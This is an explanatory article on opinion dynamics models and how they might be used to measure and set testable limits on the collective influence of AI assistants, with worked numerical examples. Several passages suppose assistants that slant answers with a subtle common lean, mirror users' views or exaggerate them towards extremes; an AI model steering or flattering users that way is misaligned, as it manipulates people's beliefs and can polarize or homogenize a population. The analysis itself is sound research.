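# Opinion Dynamics Models and the Collective Influence of AI Assistants

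## Why single conversations do not show collective effects

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people influence one another's views and what a whole population comes to believe as a result. Its mathematical models represent each person's view as a number, specify who listens to whom, and calculate what happens as everyone keeps adjusting. Sociologists, physicists, economists and computer scientists have worked on such models for decades. AI assistants such as ChatGPT are an unusual source of influence because one system talks separately and privately with a large part of the population. A small bias in its answers might change what a society believes even if no single answer looks objectionable. Researchers could use the models to calculate whether it would, and perhaps to set a limit that someone could check.

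Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre, and an assistant's answers about the plan raise the average reader's support by 0.01 on a scale from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour). The answers are accurate and calm, but they present the benefits a little earlier than the costs and in slightly warmer words. No user would notice. People's opinions differ from one another by far more than 0.01. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a researcher comparing users with non-users would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

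The same push can matter across a population. If opinions on the charge form a bell curve around 0.5 and everyone receives the push, a little over one and a half per cent of people cross the midpoint, which is enough to decide a close referendum. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it has 1.2 billion weekly active users, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.30 million conversations from public datasets and found political content in only 3.9 per cent, mostly practical requests for information or help with a text. Those conversations are not a random sample of what users do, so the overall rate may differ. But if only one weekly user in a thousand raised a particular policy question, 1.2 million people would still raise it each week.

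### Three kinds of effect

The effect of one exchange on one user is the change that the answer makes to that person. For example, a driver asks whether the charge would reduce pollution, reads the reply, and shifts in opinion from 0.50 to 0.51. Researchers can measure this change by asking people their opinions before and after the exchange and adding a comparison group. But *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that two conversations that a chatbot opens in the same way quickly diverge because the participants respond differently. Participants therefore do not all receive the same treatment.

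A cumulative effect builds up in one user over many exchanges. Suppose the driver asks something related every week, and each answer pushes her opinion up by 0.01. She probably drifts back towards her starting opinion, since keeping each push in full would take her from 0.50 to the top of the scale in fifty weeks, which is hard to believe. Let δ be the weekly push and λ her stubbornness, the weight she keeps on her starting opinion at every step. If her distance from that opinion is d this week, it will be (1 − λ)d + δ next week, and it stops growing once d = δ/λ. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.05, five times the single push. A trial of one conversation can estimate δ but not λ, so it cannot determine the ceiling.

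A collective effect is a change in a population's average opinion, in the spread of its opinions, or in how they cluster. The driver talks to her brother, who has never used an assistant, and his opinion shifts slightly, as his colleagues' opinions do later. No transcript of a conversation with an assistant records these shifts. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) simulates a related case, in which a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind these assistants) edits people's posts before others read them. The paper estimates from actual edits how far one model moved the opinion expressed in a text, applies that shift to 60 per cent of the users in a real Twitter network of about 80,000 accounts, and lets simulated opinions on abortion evolve for 100 steps. The average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the bias that a single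 round of editing would introduce without social influence, the largest ratio across the settings tested. Because equations stand in for people's behaviour, this is evidence that a network can greatly amplify a small bias, but not that any real network has done so.

A collective effect can also leave the average opinion unchanged. If an assistant draws everyone gently towards the middle, a user at 0.3 might move to 0.32 and a user at 0.7 to 0.68. Both would probably find the answer balanced. The average would still be 0.5, but the gap between them would shrink from 0.40 to 0.36. Across a population, this is homogenization, a fall in the diversity of opinions. With mirroring, the assistant instead adapts its answers to the view it infers the user holds. The same two users might then move to 0.28 and 0.72, each pleased to be understood, and the population would take a small step towards polarization,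 the gathering of opinions into separate and distant camps. An auditor looking for a common lean, a bias in the same direction for all users, would find none in either case.

Some experimental evidence suggests that group effects need not show up person by person. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), participants talked in groups while an AI system suggested messages to them. How often participants used the suggestions did not correlate significantly with changes in their average distance in opinion from their contacts. The correlation was −0.05 among 182 people with one type of assistance and 0.10 among 188 with another. The study treats this result as consistent with a network-level mechanism, but samples of that size could easily miss a weak individual link, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

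### The parts of an opinion model

Following an effect from the driver to her brother's colleagues requires a model of a group of people. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) formally defines such a model by a network of people, their starting opinions, a rule for updating those opinions, and whether everyone updates at once or only some at a time. The model's output is the long-run pattern of opinions.

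Turning an opinion into a number involves choices. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, list formats ranging from yes or no to a continuous scale. The European Social Survey, for instance, asks people to place their view of the European Union between 0 ("Unification already gone too far") and 10 (it should go further). Dividing the answer by ten converts it to a 0-to-1 scale. The number omits information, including any reasons the person might have given. Starnini and colleagues also warn that assigning the low number to one side of a question introduces a bias.

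The influence matrix W is a table of who influences whom. Its entry W_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j's view, and each row sums to 1. If the first person's row is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they rely mostly on their own current view, listen a fair amount to the second person and barely listen to the third. The weights need not be mutual. For example, a newspaper columnist may influence thousands of readers who have no influence on her.

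The update rule computes tomorrow's opinions from today's, and changing it can produce two camps instead of consensus, even when the people, their starting opinions and their ties stay the same. Suppose three people hold opinions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and each gives equal weight to all three. If they simply average, everyone is at about 0.47 after one step and stays there. If they instead ignore anyone whose opinion is more than 0.4 from their own (a cut-off called the confidence bound, ε), the first two meet at 0.25 and the third stays at 0.9.

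An opinion dynamics model can represent an assistant as one more source to which every user gives some weight, or as a filter on what users pass to one another. These approaches are similar. Tsirtsis and colleagues show that, in the simplest version of their model, a filter has the same effect as an "invisible neighbor" that influences every user and whose opinion never changes.

### Rules about outputs and rules about effects

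To guarantee something about a system, engineers first write a formal specification, which states what the system must or must not do precisely enough that a procedure can decide whether a given behaviour satisfies it. An example is "The lift doors are never open while the cabin is moving." A verified guarantee consists of such a property, a model of the world, and a procedure that shows the property holds in that model. For the lift, the model lists the possible states of the controller, doors and motor, and the possible steps between them. The procedure searches every state the lift can reach for one in which the doors are open while the cabin is moving. If there is none, the property holds in the model. But if the real lift has a door sensor that sometimes sticks and the model doesn't include this, passengers are still in danger even though the proof is correct.

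The counterpart for an assistant would be a collective specification, a precise and checkable statement of which population-level effects it may have. For example, it could require that, with probability at least 0.99, the average opinion on the road charge after one year lies within 0.02 of where it would have been without the assistant. The model would describe how opinions change. If it is simple enough, the checking procedure might be algebra. Otherwise it might be statistical model checking, which means simulating many populations and estimating, with a stated error, how often the property holds.

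This is a rule about effects, which is a different kind of rule from one about outputs, such as "Answers on contested policies must give the main arguments on each side." An auditor can apply an output rule using only transcripts, though this is not always easy. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that LLMs tilted people's posts even when instructed to preserve their meaning. On atheism, the models tilted posts away from the opinion they gave when asked directly, so a test of stated opinions would have predicted the wrong direction.

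The text of conversations is not enough to apply a rule about effects, because the same text affects different people differently. Without conversation among users, the driver's ceiling is δ/λ. In a population with λ = 0.5, a push of 0.01 has a ceiling of 0.02, so the assistant just meets the limit. With λ = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.10, five times the limit, even though the transcripts could be identical.

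The people around a user may matter as well as the user's temperament. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) examine the argument that millions of repeated consultations quietly shape what people regard as reasonable. They simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. An assistant instructed to be neutral had a considerably stronger effect in groups of similar people than in mixed ones, possibly because similar people would otherwise have reinforced each other's views. LLMs played the human participants, and Grisold and Schneider offer the results as hypotheses for others to test.

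A randomized trial can measure the effects of a single exchange directly, with little need for a theory of how people change their minds. Collective effects are harder to measure because the control group talks to the treated group, so the influence reaches both groups and distorts the comparison. Randomizing whole groups helps, but experimental groups are small and meet briefly, while a developer wants to know before release what a year of use by a billion people will do. Predicting that from a trial requires a model, even if it is only the unstated assumption that effects add up.

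### The argument for a testable collective limit

The case that opinion models can ground a limit of this sort rests on seven premises.

1. The collective harm has a definition. "Homogenization" names a worry, and a limit needs a quantity, such as the spread of opinions, together with a level at which a change in it counts as harm.
2. A baseline exists. A movement of 0.02 means little except by comparison with a counterfactual baseline, the opinions that the population would have held under a stated alternative. Nobody observes that population, and it is not obvious whether its members would be using a search engine, a rival assistant or nothing.
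3. Analysts can isolate the assistant's part. Views on a road charge also respond to fuel prices and election campaigns, and users steer their own conversations.
4. A limit on the collective effect translates into limits on conduct. Developers control answers and have no control over what users later tell their friends. Someone must therefore work back from the population to an influence budget, a cap on the push per user or per exchange.
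5. The result survives uncertainty about the model. The three people above ended in one camp or two depending on the update rule, so a guarantee that holds for one family of models may fail for another.
6. Somebody can check it. A simulated population with random encounters has far too many possible histories to search one by one, as the lift engineer does, and an outside auditor may lack the data that the developer has.
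7. The model fits people, closely enough that what holds in it also holds, more or less, outside it.

The argument needs all seven to be true. If each were 90 per cent likely and independent of the rest, the chance of all seven being true would be a little under 50 per cent. They are probably not independent, since a model that fitted people very well would remove most of the worry about which model to choose.

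Without a definition or a baseline, a proof has nothing to limit. If only the model's fit to people fails, the proof is still valid, but for an imaginary population. It might still help a developer compare two versions of an assistant, provided the model's errors distort both to a similar degree.

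## Averaging models: DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen

In the simplest update rule, everyone replaces their opinion at each step with a weighted average of the opinions around them, usually including their own. The social psychologist John French proposed a version in 1956 to measure what he called social power, a person's ability to move a group. The statistician Morris DeGroot gave the rule its general form in 1974. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017), he wanted a way for a panel of experts to merge their probability estimates, even if no expert knew what the whole panel thought. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) describes his contribution as applying standard results about random processes to a social setting, which is why mathematicians can prove so much about the model.

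In symbols, the DeGroot rule is

x(t+1) = W x(t),

where x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions at step t and W is the influence matrix. For person i, this means multiplying each person j's current opinion by the weight W_ij and adding up the results.

### Three people reach agreement

Take the driver, her brother and one of his colleagues. The driver and the colleague have never met. Each of the three splits their weight equally among themselves and the people they know, so the rows of W are (1/2, 1/2, 0) for the driver, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the brother and (0, 1/2, 1/2) for the colleague. Proskurnikov and Tempo use the same small network as an example. Suppose the three start at 0.50, 0.90 and 0.25 on the road charge. After one step the driver is at (0.50 + 0.90)/2 = 0.70, the brother at (0.50 + 0.90 + 0.25)/3 = 0.55, and the colleague at (0.90 + 0.25)/2 = 0.575. Repeating the calculation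 gives:

| Step | Driver | Brother | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.550 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.608 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 0.585 |
| 4 | 0.608 | 0.600 | 0.592 |

The gap between the driver and the colleague halves at every step, and all three opinions approach 0.60. This is above the plain average of their starting opinions, 0.55, because both of the others listen to the brother, who started highest.

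We can see how much more by adding twice the driver's opinion, three times the brother's and twice the colleague's. This total starts at 4.2, and each averaging step leaves it unchanged. Once all three hold the same opinion, seven times that opinion must equal 4.2, so the opinion is 0.60. The influence weights are therefore 2/7 for the driver, 3/7 for the brother and 2/7 for the colleague.

The same reasoning works for any network that reaches consensus. Let p be the row vector of influence weights, which sum to 1. If pW = p, the weighted total p·x stays the same at every step, so the final common opinion must be p·x(0). Such a p is a left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1. The equation means that person j's influence weight is the sum, over everyone who listens to j, of the listener's influence weight times the weight they give j. Golub (2026), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, compares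 this to high school, where "the cool kids are the ones that the cool kids pay attention to". He adds that a person can become highly influential through a single listener, if that listener is influential enough.

Suppose everyone in a group can influence everyone else, directly or through others. The group then reaches consensus from every starting point if and only if its network is aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its closed loops of influence have no common divisor greater than 1. This excludes, for example, two people who each adopt the other's last opinion and so swap opinions forever. If everyone gives at least some weight to their own current view, such cycling cannot happen, and consensus requires only that at least one person's influence eventually reaches everybody. Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that convergence depends only on who listens to whom, so changing the sizes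 of the weights does not affect whether the group agrees, as long as they stay above zero.

Agreement in the DeGroot model is not evidence of accuracy. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) shows that large crowds converge on the truth only if the greatest influence weight shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows.

### A source that never changes its opinion

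Adding an assistant whose answers always express an opinion of 0.8 gives the matrix a fourth member, which gives all its weight to itself. Only the driver consults it, and she gives it a weight of 0.01, taken equally from the weights she had given herself and her brother.

All three end at 0.8. In *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021) call such a member a "bot" and prove that a single one brings everyone to its own opinion in any finite connected network. They describe the result as already known. Their proof is for equal weights, but it works for unequal ones too. We can trace where the colleague's current opinion came from by picking one of the people he listened to at the last step, at random with probabilities equal to his weights, then one of the people that person listened to a step earlier, and so on back to the beginning. The colleague's opinion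 is the average of the starting opinions where such trails end. A trail that reaches the assistant stays there, because the assistant's row puts all its weight on itself. A trail from anywhere in the network has some chance of reaching the assistant within a few steps, so after enough steps nearly every trail has reached it, and the other starting opinions have almost no weight left.

The weight that the driver gives the assistant affects only how fast the three approach 0.8, not where they end up. If the three had already agreed on 0.60, their distance from 0.8 would halve about every 243 steps, which is a little under five years if a step is a week. With a weight of 0.10, it would halve about every 25 steps.

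This makes the plain DeGroot model unsuitable for setting limits on a fixed source's influence. Suppose a collective specification requires the long-run average to stay within 0.02 of 0.60. An assistant fixed at 0.8 breaks the limit at any positive weight, whether 0.01 or 0.00001, so the only permissible weight is zero. A regulator could instead limit the effect after one year, and smaller weights would then help. But the permissible weight would depend on how much real time one step represents, which the model does not specify.

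Adding other fixed sources changes the opinion people settle on, but ordinary people's initial opinions still have no effect on it. Proskurnikov and Tempo give the example of a person who gives equal weight to two others whose opinions never change. She ends up halfway between them, whatever she thought at first. If the driver also read a columnist who never moved from 0.2, and gave the columnist the same small weight as the assistant, she, her brother and the colleague would all settle at 0.5. Given the fixed sources' opinions, only their relative weights would affect this result.

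A constant bias can shift opinions even further than a fixed opinion can. Amir and colleagues note that if everyone hears their neighbours' opinions as slightly higher than they are, opinions grow without limit, however small the error. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gather at 1. The paper proposes that people ignore small differences. They keep their opinion if it is within a set tolerance of their neighbours' average, and otherwise move only far enough to come within it. A bot then affects only people within a certain distance of it, provided that nobody in the network has too many neighbours and the number of people within reach doesn't grow too fast with distance. This helps little against a popular assistant, because it is one step away from every user.

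### People who hold on to their starting opinion

A different remedy is to let people keep some attachment to where they began. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, developed the standard model of this kind. At each step a person gives weight λ to their own starting opinion and shares out the remaining 1 − λ as in DeGroot's rule. If everyone is equally stubborn, the Friedkin–Johnsen rule is

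x(t+1) = λ x(0) + (1 − λ) W x(t).

Proskurnikov and Tempo use λ for susceptibility, which is 1 minus the stubbornness used here, as do Shirzadi and colleagues. As stubbornness falls towards zero, the settled opinions approach the DeGroot consensus. Proskurnikov and Tempo also interpret the rule as a compromise, because the average it gives each person minimises a weighted sum of squared distances from other people's current opinions and from that person's own original opinion.

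With λ = 0.2 for all three people and the assistant left out for now, their opinions settle at about 0.60, 0.65 and 0.52, much closer together than at the start but never equal. Even if all three were at 0.60, applying the rule once would separate them again, because each is pulled toward their own starting opinion. The brother would move up to 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66, the colleague down to 0.53, and the driver down to 0.58. Nobody in the model moves away from anyone else, so lasting disagreement does not require hostility. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) makes the general point that purely positive influence can leave permanent clusters if people differ in what else acts on them.

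The settled opinions x* are those that the rule leaves unchanged, so x* = λ x(0) + (1 − λ) W x*. Solving for x* gives

x* = λ [I − (1 − λ)W]⁻¹ x(0),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of opinions as it is, and the exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse. Expanding the inverse shows what it does. With λ = 0.2, a person's settled opinion is 0.2 times their own starting opinion, plus 0.16 times the average starting opinion of those they listen to, plus 0.128 times the average two steps away, and so on. The coefficients sum to 1. Every settled opinion is therefore a weighted average of starting opinions, but each person has a different average.

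Friedkin and Johnsen took this to show that one process of influence can produce both conformity and conflict. Sociology's theorists of conformity and theorists of conflict had been arguing for decades. If everyone else in a group starts with the same opinion, the remaining member moves towards it, but if the others disagree, the result depends on whose influence reaches that member.

Stubbornness also makes final opinions depend on how much weight the assistant gets. If the assistant is added back at 0.8 and the driver gives it 0.01 of the weight she shares out, she settles about 0.003 higher than she would have without it, her brother about 0.002 higher and the colleague about 0.001 higher. If she gives it 0.10, she settles about 0.03 higher. In the plain model, both weights brought all three people to 0.8.

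### The long-run effect of a constant push

An assistant need not have a fixed opinion. It may instead have a common lean that moves users upwards wherever they stand. A fixed source pulls less as a user approaches its position, whereas this kind of influence is a constant push δ. Adding it to the rule gives

x(t+1) = λ x(0) + (1 − λ) W x(t) + δ,

with δ added to everyone's opinion at every step.

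Compare the population with an identical one that has no assistant. After the first step, everyone in the first population is δ higher than their counterpart in the second. If everyone is higher by the same amount s, then so is every weighted average of their opinions, because each row of W sums to 1. At the next step the difference is therefore (1 − λ)s + δ for everyone. The driver who talked to nobody followed the same rule, so the ceiling is the same:

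s = δ/λ.

With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.2 as before, every opinion shifts by about 0.045 within ten steps and by 0.05 in the long run.

Conversation leaves the driver's ceiling unchanged because the people she talks to have all moved as far as she has, so they don't pull her either way. This no longer holds if the assistant pushes only some people. Pushing only the driver, by 0.01 a step, raises the average of the three by about 0.015. Pushing only her brother by the same amount raises it by about 0.021, because two people listen to him.

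When pushes are unequal, the simple formula requires balanced weights. This means that each person receives as much total weight as they give, so the columns of W sum to 1 as well as the rows. The shift in the average is then the average push divided by λ, whoever the users are. For example, if 60 per cent of a balanced population uses the assistant and each user receives a push of 0.01, the average push is 0.006 and the long-run shift is 0.03. Real networks are not balanced, as the columnist with thousands of readers shows. Applying the formula to them means assuming that the assistant's users are no more influential than anyone else.

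The derivation also assumes that opinions never reach the limits 0 and 1. Someone who would otherwise settle at 0.98 cannot rise by 0.05. Capping opinions at 1 can only reduce the effect of an upward push, so δ/λ is still an upper bound, though it may overstate the shift in a population that is already close to unanimous.

The formula also depends on a more serious assumption, that people's starting opinions never change. Shirzadi and colleagues describe the starting opinion as private and innate, distinct from the one a person expresses. A year of conversations with an assistant might change the innate opinion too. If everyone's starting opinion rose by 0.03, every settled opinion would rise by 0.03 on top of δ/λ, and if starting opinions kept rising, the total shift would have no ceiling.

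### What averaging leaves out

Neither model represents why people change their opinions. The driver may raise her support because she read a careful estimate of the effect on asthma or because her brother repeated a slogan, and both cases look the same in the models if her support rises by the same amount. A limit based on these models would therefore not distinguish between informing people and manipulating them.

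The models also don't represent evidence. Someone weighing evidence would discount an opinion that only repeats their own, but the driver averages in her brother's view as though it were independent, even when it has moved because of hers. Learning a great deal about the subject doesn't make her opinion harder to change.

The influence matrix also stays fixed. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) calls this a restrictive assumption. Friedkin and Johnsen began with a more general framework in which the weights could differ in every period, then held everything constant to obtain a solvable model. The assumption is especially awkward for assistants, because a driver who starts asking an assistant about traffic policy may stop asking her brother, which changes W and reduces his influence on her.

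Mossel and Tamuz conclude that models of this sort have very limited implications for real life and can serve at most as allegories. That may be too severe for Friedkin–Johnsen, which researchers have tested experimentally in small and medium-sized groups. But both models ignore that people often discount a view because it is far from their own, and this omission can change the outcome completely. In both models, the brother gives his colleague a third of the weight he shares out whether their opinions differ by 0.05 or by 0.65, so he moves further towards his colleague the more they disagree.

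## Bounded-confidence models and other rules that depend on disagreement

Plain averaging models usually end in agreement, so they don't explain lasting divisions. The social psychologist Robert Abelson, who built an early averaging model, wondered "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" seen in divided communities. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018) treats his question as a founding problem of the field. One answer is bounded confidence, in which people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. Two groups of researchers proposed it independently in 2000, according to *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007).

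### The Hegselmann–Krause rule

Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, made the better-known version famous. At each step, everyone adopts the plain average of all opinions within ε of their own, including their own:

x_i(t+1) = average of x_j(t) over all j with |x_j(t) − x_i(t)| ≤ ε.

This is DeGroot's rule with an influence matrix that changes at every step. If person i has four people in range, counting themselves, each gets a weight of 1/4 and everyone else gets zero.

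Take five residents with opinions on the road charge between 0.22 and 0.76, and let ε = 0.2.

| Step | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.220 | 0.260 | 0.400 | 0.580 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.365 | 0.580 | 0.670 |
| 2 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

At first C is the only link between the two sides. C listens to two people with lower opinions, A and B, and only one with a higher opinion, D, so C moves down to 0.365. D listens to C and E, who are equally far away in opposite directions, and stays at 0.58. C and D are now 0.215 apart, so they stop listening to each other, and one step later the group has settled into two clusters. If the residents had kept listening to the same people as at the start, they would all have ended at 0.42. With ε = 0.22 instead of 0.20, C and D keep listening to each other and all five agree on 0.43.

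Proskurnikov and Tempo's tutorial gives several general results. The process always stops after a finite number of steps, and any two people then either agree exactly or differ by more than ε. If two neighbouring opinions on the scale are more than ε apart at any step, that gap never closes. A chain of up to four people, each within ε of the next, always reaches agreement, and the shortest chain that can split has five people.

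For a large group whose opinions start evenly spread over the scale, a rule of thumb predicts about 1/(2ε) final clusters, spaced about 2ε apart. Roughly speaking, each cluster absorbs the people within ε on either side of it. Proskurnikov and Tempo compared this prediction with simulations of 100 people who started with the same opinions each time:

| ε | Predicted clusters, 1/(2ε) rounded | Clusters in the simulation |
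|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.06 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.11 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 |

The number of clusters generally falls as people become more open-minded, but it rises when the confidence bound is between 0.05 and 0.06 and again between 0.11 and 0.12. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) admits that he and Krause missed this in 2002, when they believed the transitions were smooth. He now calls them "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic" and argues that researchers must compute the model with exact fractions because the usual rounding in computer arithmetic is not accurate enough.

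The value of ε needed for general agreement also depends on the network. For very large populations, Starnini and colleagues give a value of about 0.2 if the number of contacts per person grows with the population, and 0.5 if that number stays fixed.

### The Deffuant–Weisbuch rule

The second version replaces the simultaneous averaging with chance meetings. At each step two people meet at random. If their opinions differ by more than ε, nothing happens. Otherwise each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other:

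x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + μ[x_j(t) − x_i(t)], and the same for j with the roles exchanged.

With μ = 1/2, both people move to the midpoint between their opinions. Opinions again settle into clusters, but which people end up in the same cluster can depend on who met first. Suppose C, at 0.40, first meets A, at 0.22. Both move to 0.31, and C is then too far from D to be influenced. If C had met D first, both would have moved to 0.49, too far from A and B to be influenced by them. The model therefore predicts several possible outcomes, with different probabilities, even when an analyst knows everyone's starting opinion and ε exactly.

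Smaller values of μ can produce less division. Starnini and colleagues explain that people then hold intermediate opinions for longer, which gives them time to draw in others who would otherwise remain near the extremes.

### A small push across the threshold

Suppose ε = 0.2 and two people hold opinions of 0.40 and 0.605. The difference is 0.205, so they never influence each other. If an assistant pushes the first person up by 0.01, to 0.41, the difference falls to 0.195, they start to influence each other, and both end at their average, 0.5075. The first person ends 0.1075 higher than without the push, which is more than ten times the size of the push. The second person, who never used the assistant, ends 0.0975 lower, even though the push was upward.

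The ratio of effect to push has no upper limit. If the second person starts at 0.6001, a push of 0.0001 changes the first person's final opinion by about a thousand times that amount. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, by contrast, the effect of a constant push is never more than 1/λ times its size. A push can also separate people. Two people at 0.40 and 0.595 would have met halfway, but if a push first moves the one at 0.40 down to 0.39, they stay apart permanently.

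The average opinion barely changes. In the first example it rises by 0.005, which is exactly the average push, while the gap between the two people disappears. Under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule, the two people in a meeting always move by equal and opposite amounts, so meetings do not change the average. In any population, a single round of pushes therefore changes the long-run average by exactly the average push, provided that nobody reaches the end of the scale. A collective specification that limited only the average would not rule out a merger of two camps.

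Pushing everyone equally leaves the differences between their opinions unchanged, so it doesn't bring any of them within range of each other. The threshold matters when only some people use the assistant, or when it pushes people by different amounts. But neither rule ties people to their starting opinions, so an equal push repeated at every step would carry everyone to the top of the scale.

The example shows that someone who wants to bound the collective effect cannot assume it is proportional to the push. It does not predict how two actual people would behave, because nobody has a cut-off so exact that they listen at a difference of 0.200 and stop at 0.201. Proskurnikov and Tempo cite a proof that small random disturbances destroy the clusters in the Hegselmann–Krause model and bring the group close to agreement. With such disturbances, the two people would probably have drifted into range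 anyway, and the push would only have made this happen sooner.

### An assistant with one fixed opinion

To add an assistant to these models, a modeler has to decide whether users ignore its answers when those are far from their own opinion, as they would ignore a person's. Averaging models don't require this decision.

Suppose they do, and the assistant counts as one more voice in the Hegselmann–Krause rule. It always expresses an opinion of 0.8, and the five residents start as before with ε = 0.2. At first only E is close enough to listen. E stays higher than it did without the assistant and pulls D up until D is also in range of the assistant, and both end at 0.8. A, B and C settle at 0.317, as they did without the assistant. The distance between the two clusters grows from 0.31 to 0.48.

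An assistant fixed at 0.5 has the opposite effect on the same people. It is in range of both C and D and holds them close enough to keep listening to each other. A, B and E follow, and all five end at 0.5. A fixed source can divide this group or bring it to agreement, depending on where its opinion lies relative to theirs.

Users may instead take account of the assistant however far its answer is from their own view. Hegselmann and Krause later studied such a rule, in which some people give a fixed weight a to a constant signal T and the remaining 1 − a to the average opinion of those within ε of their own view. They called the signal the truth, but the mathematics is the same for a false one. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, everyone who gives the signal any weight ends at T, while those who give it none either end at T or stop at least ε away from it. If all five residents use an assistant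 fixed at 0.8, they all end at 0.8 even with a weight of 0.01, as in the plain DeGroot model.

When some people don't use the assistant, a stronger influence can bring fewer of them to its position. Suppose a user at 0.50 talks to a neighbour at 0.40 who never consults it. With a = 0.5, the user moves to 0.625 and the neighbour to 0.45. They are still in range, and both eventually reach 0.8. With a = 0.6, the user moves to 0.66, which is 0.21 from the neighbour and out of range, so the neighbour stays at 0.45 permanently. Similarly, in simulations that Proskurnikov and Tempo describe, a few people fixed at the signal's value could bring about a consensus that a larger number prevented.

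The outcome is even harder to predict when fixed sources compete. In *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, Glass and Glass (2020) simulated two stubborn groups competing to influence everyone else. In many cases, the most successful group was of intermediate size and held an opinion between the center and the extremes. Small changes in the parameters could switch the whole population from one group to the other.

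Which assumption suits an assistant is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between topics. A driver who opposes the charge may dismiss a favourable answer as she would a campaigner's leaflet. Or she may treat the assistant as a reference work and accept its figures without seeing it as someone who disagrees with her.

### An assistant that mirrors each user

The confidence bound does not protect users from an assistant that mirrors their views, because an answer that matches a user's own view is always within the bound. The effect depends on whether the assistant repeats that view or exaggerates it.

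If it repeats the view exactly, and the user gives it a weight m, the rule becomes

x_i(t+1) = m x_i(t) + (1 − m) × (the average within ε).

Users move in the same direction as before, but more slowly. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe models with this form as "inertial", though they do not apply them to assistants. For the five residents with m = 0.5, the echo removes the two clusters. C moves only to 0.3825 at the first step, which leaves a gap of 0.1975 to D, so the two stay linked and all five residents eventually agree on about 0.43. Slower movement has the same benefit here as a small μ in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model. This is one small example, and in other groups an echo may only delay the result. If m is close to 1, the delay could be so long that opinions hardly change in practice.

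By contrast, an assistant that exaggerates users' opinions pushes them towards the extremes. Suppose its answers always lie slightly further from 0.5 than the user's opinion, and push the user outwards by 0.01 a step. Once the residents have formed their clusters at 0.317 and 0.625, the lower one takes 32 steps to reach 0 and the upper one 38 steps to reach 1, so the group polarizes. A group that had already agreed on 0.43 would drift to 0 together, becoming radical without splitting.

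### Discounting, biased assimilation and repulsion

Bounded confidence produces lasting clusters because influence falls to exactly zero beyond ε. Influence that only weakens with distance is not enough, as *A Multi-Agent Model for Opinion Evolution under Cognitive Biases* (Alvim, Gaspar da Silva and colleagues, 2024) shows. In its model, a person reacts to each difference of opinion through a function that can vary between relationships. One such function, for confirmation bias, produces a pull of about 0.25 at a difference of 0.5 but only about 0.09 at a difference of 0.9. The paper proves that a group in which everyone can influence everyone else reaches consensus if each person's reaction is continuous and moves them part of the way towards the other view, however small. With such reactions, a source that nobody influences, such as a fixed assistant, brings everyone to its own opinion.

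With biased assimilation, people give more weight to evidence that supports what they already think. Starnini and colleagues give a rule that Dandekar and others proposed in 2013. Let w be the weight a person gives to their own opinion, d the total weight they give to others, and s the weighted sum of the others' opinions. Then

x(t+1) = [w x + x^b s] / [w + x^b s + (1 − x)^b (d − s)],

where x is the person's current opinion and b is the strength of the bias. When b = 0, this is ordinary averaging. For someone who listens only to a perfectly balanced assistant at 0.5, with w = d = 1, averaging would take an opinion of 0.60 to 0.55. With b = 2, it goes to about 0.62, and an opinion of 0.40 goes to about 0.38. Balanced answers then push people apart, and if they continue, everyone who isn't exactly at 0.5 ends at 0 or 1. An assistant at 0.8 moves the dividing line to 0.2. People who start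 above 0.2 end at 1, beyond the assistant's own position, while people who start below it end at 0. When people also listen to one another, Starnini and colleagues report that this bias promotes polarization particularly in networks where similar people are connected.

Repulsion means moving away from views that are too distant. A standard rule keeps the pairwise meetings of the Deffuant–Weisbuch model and adds a second threshold r, larger than ε. Two people who differ by more than r each move away from the other by a fraction μ of the gap, up to the ends of the scale. With r = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, for example, people at 0.2 and 0.9 move to 0.13 and 0.97. If r instead equals ε, the only possible final states are consensus and two opposed camps. An assistant at 0.8 that users treat like any other speaker would attract users near it and, with r = 0.5, push those below 0.3 towards 0. Researchers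 dispute whether real people react this way.

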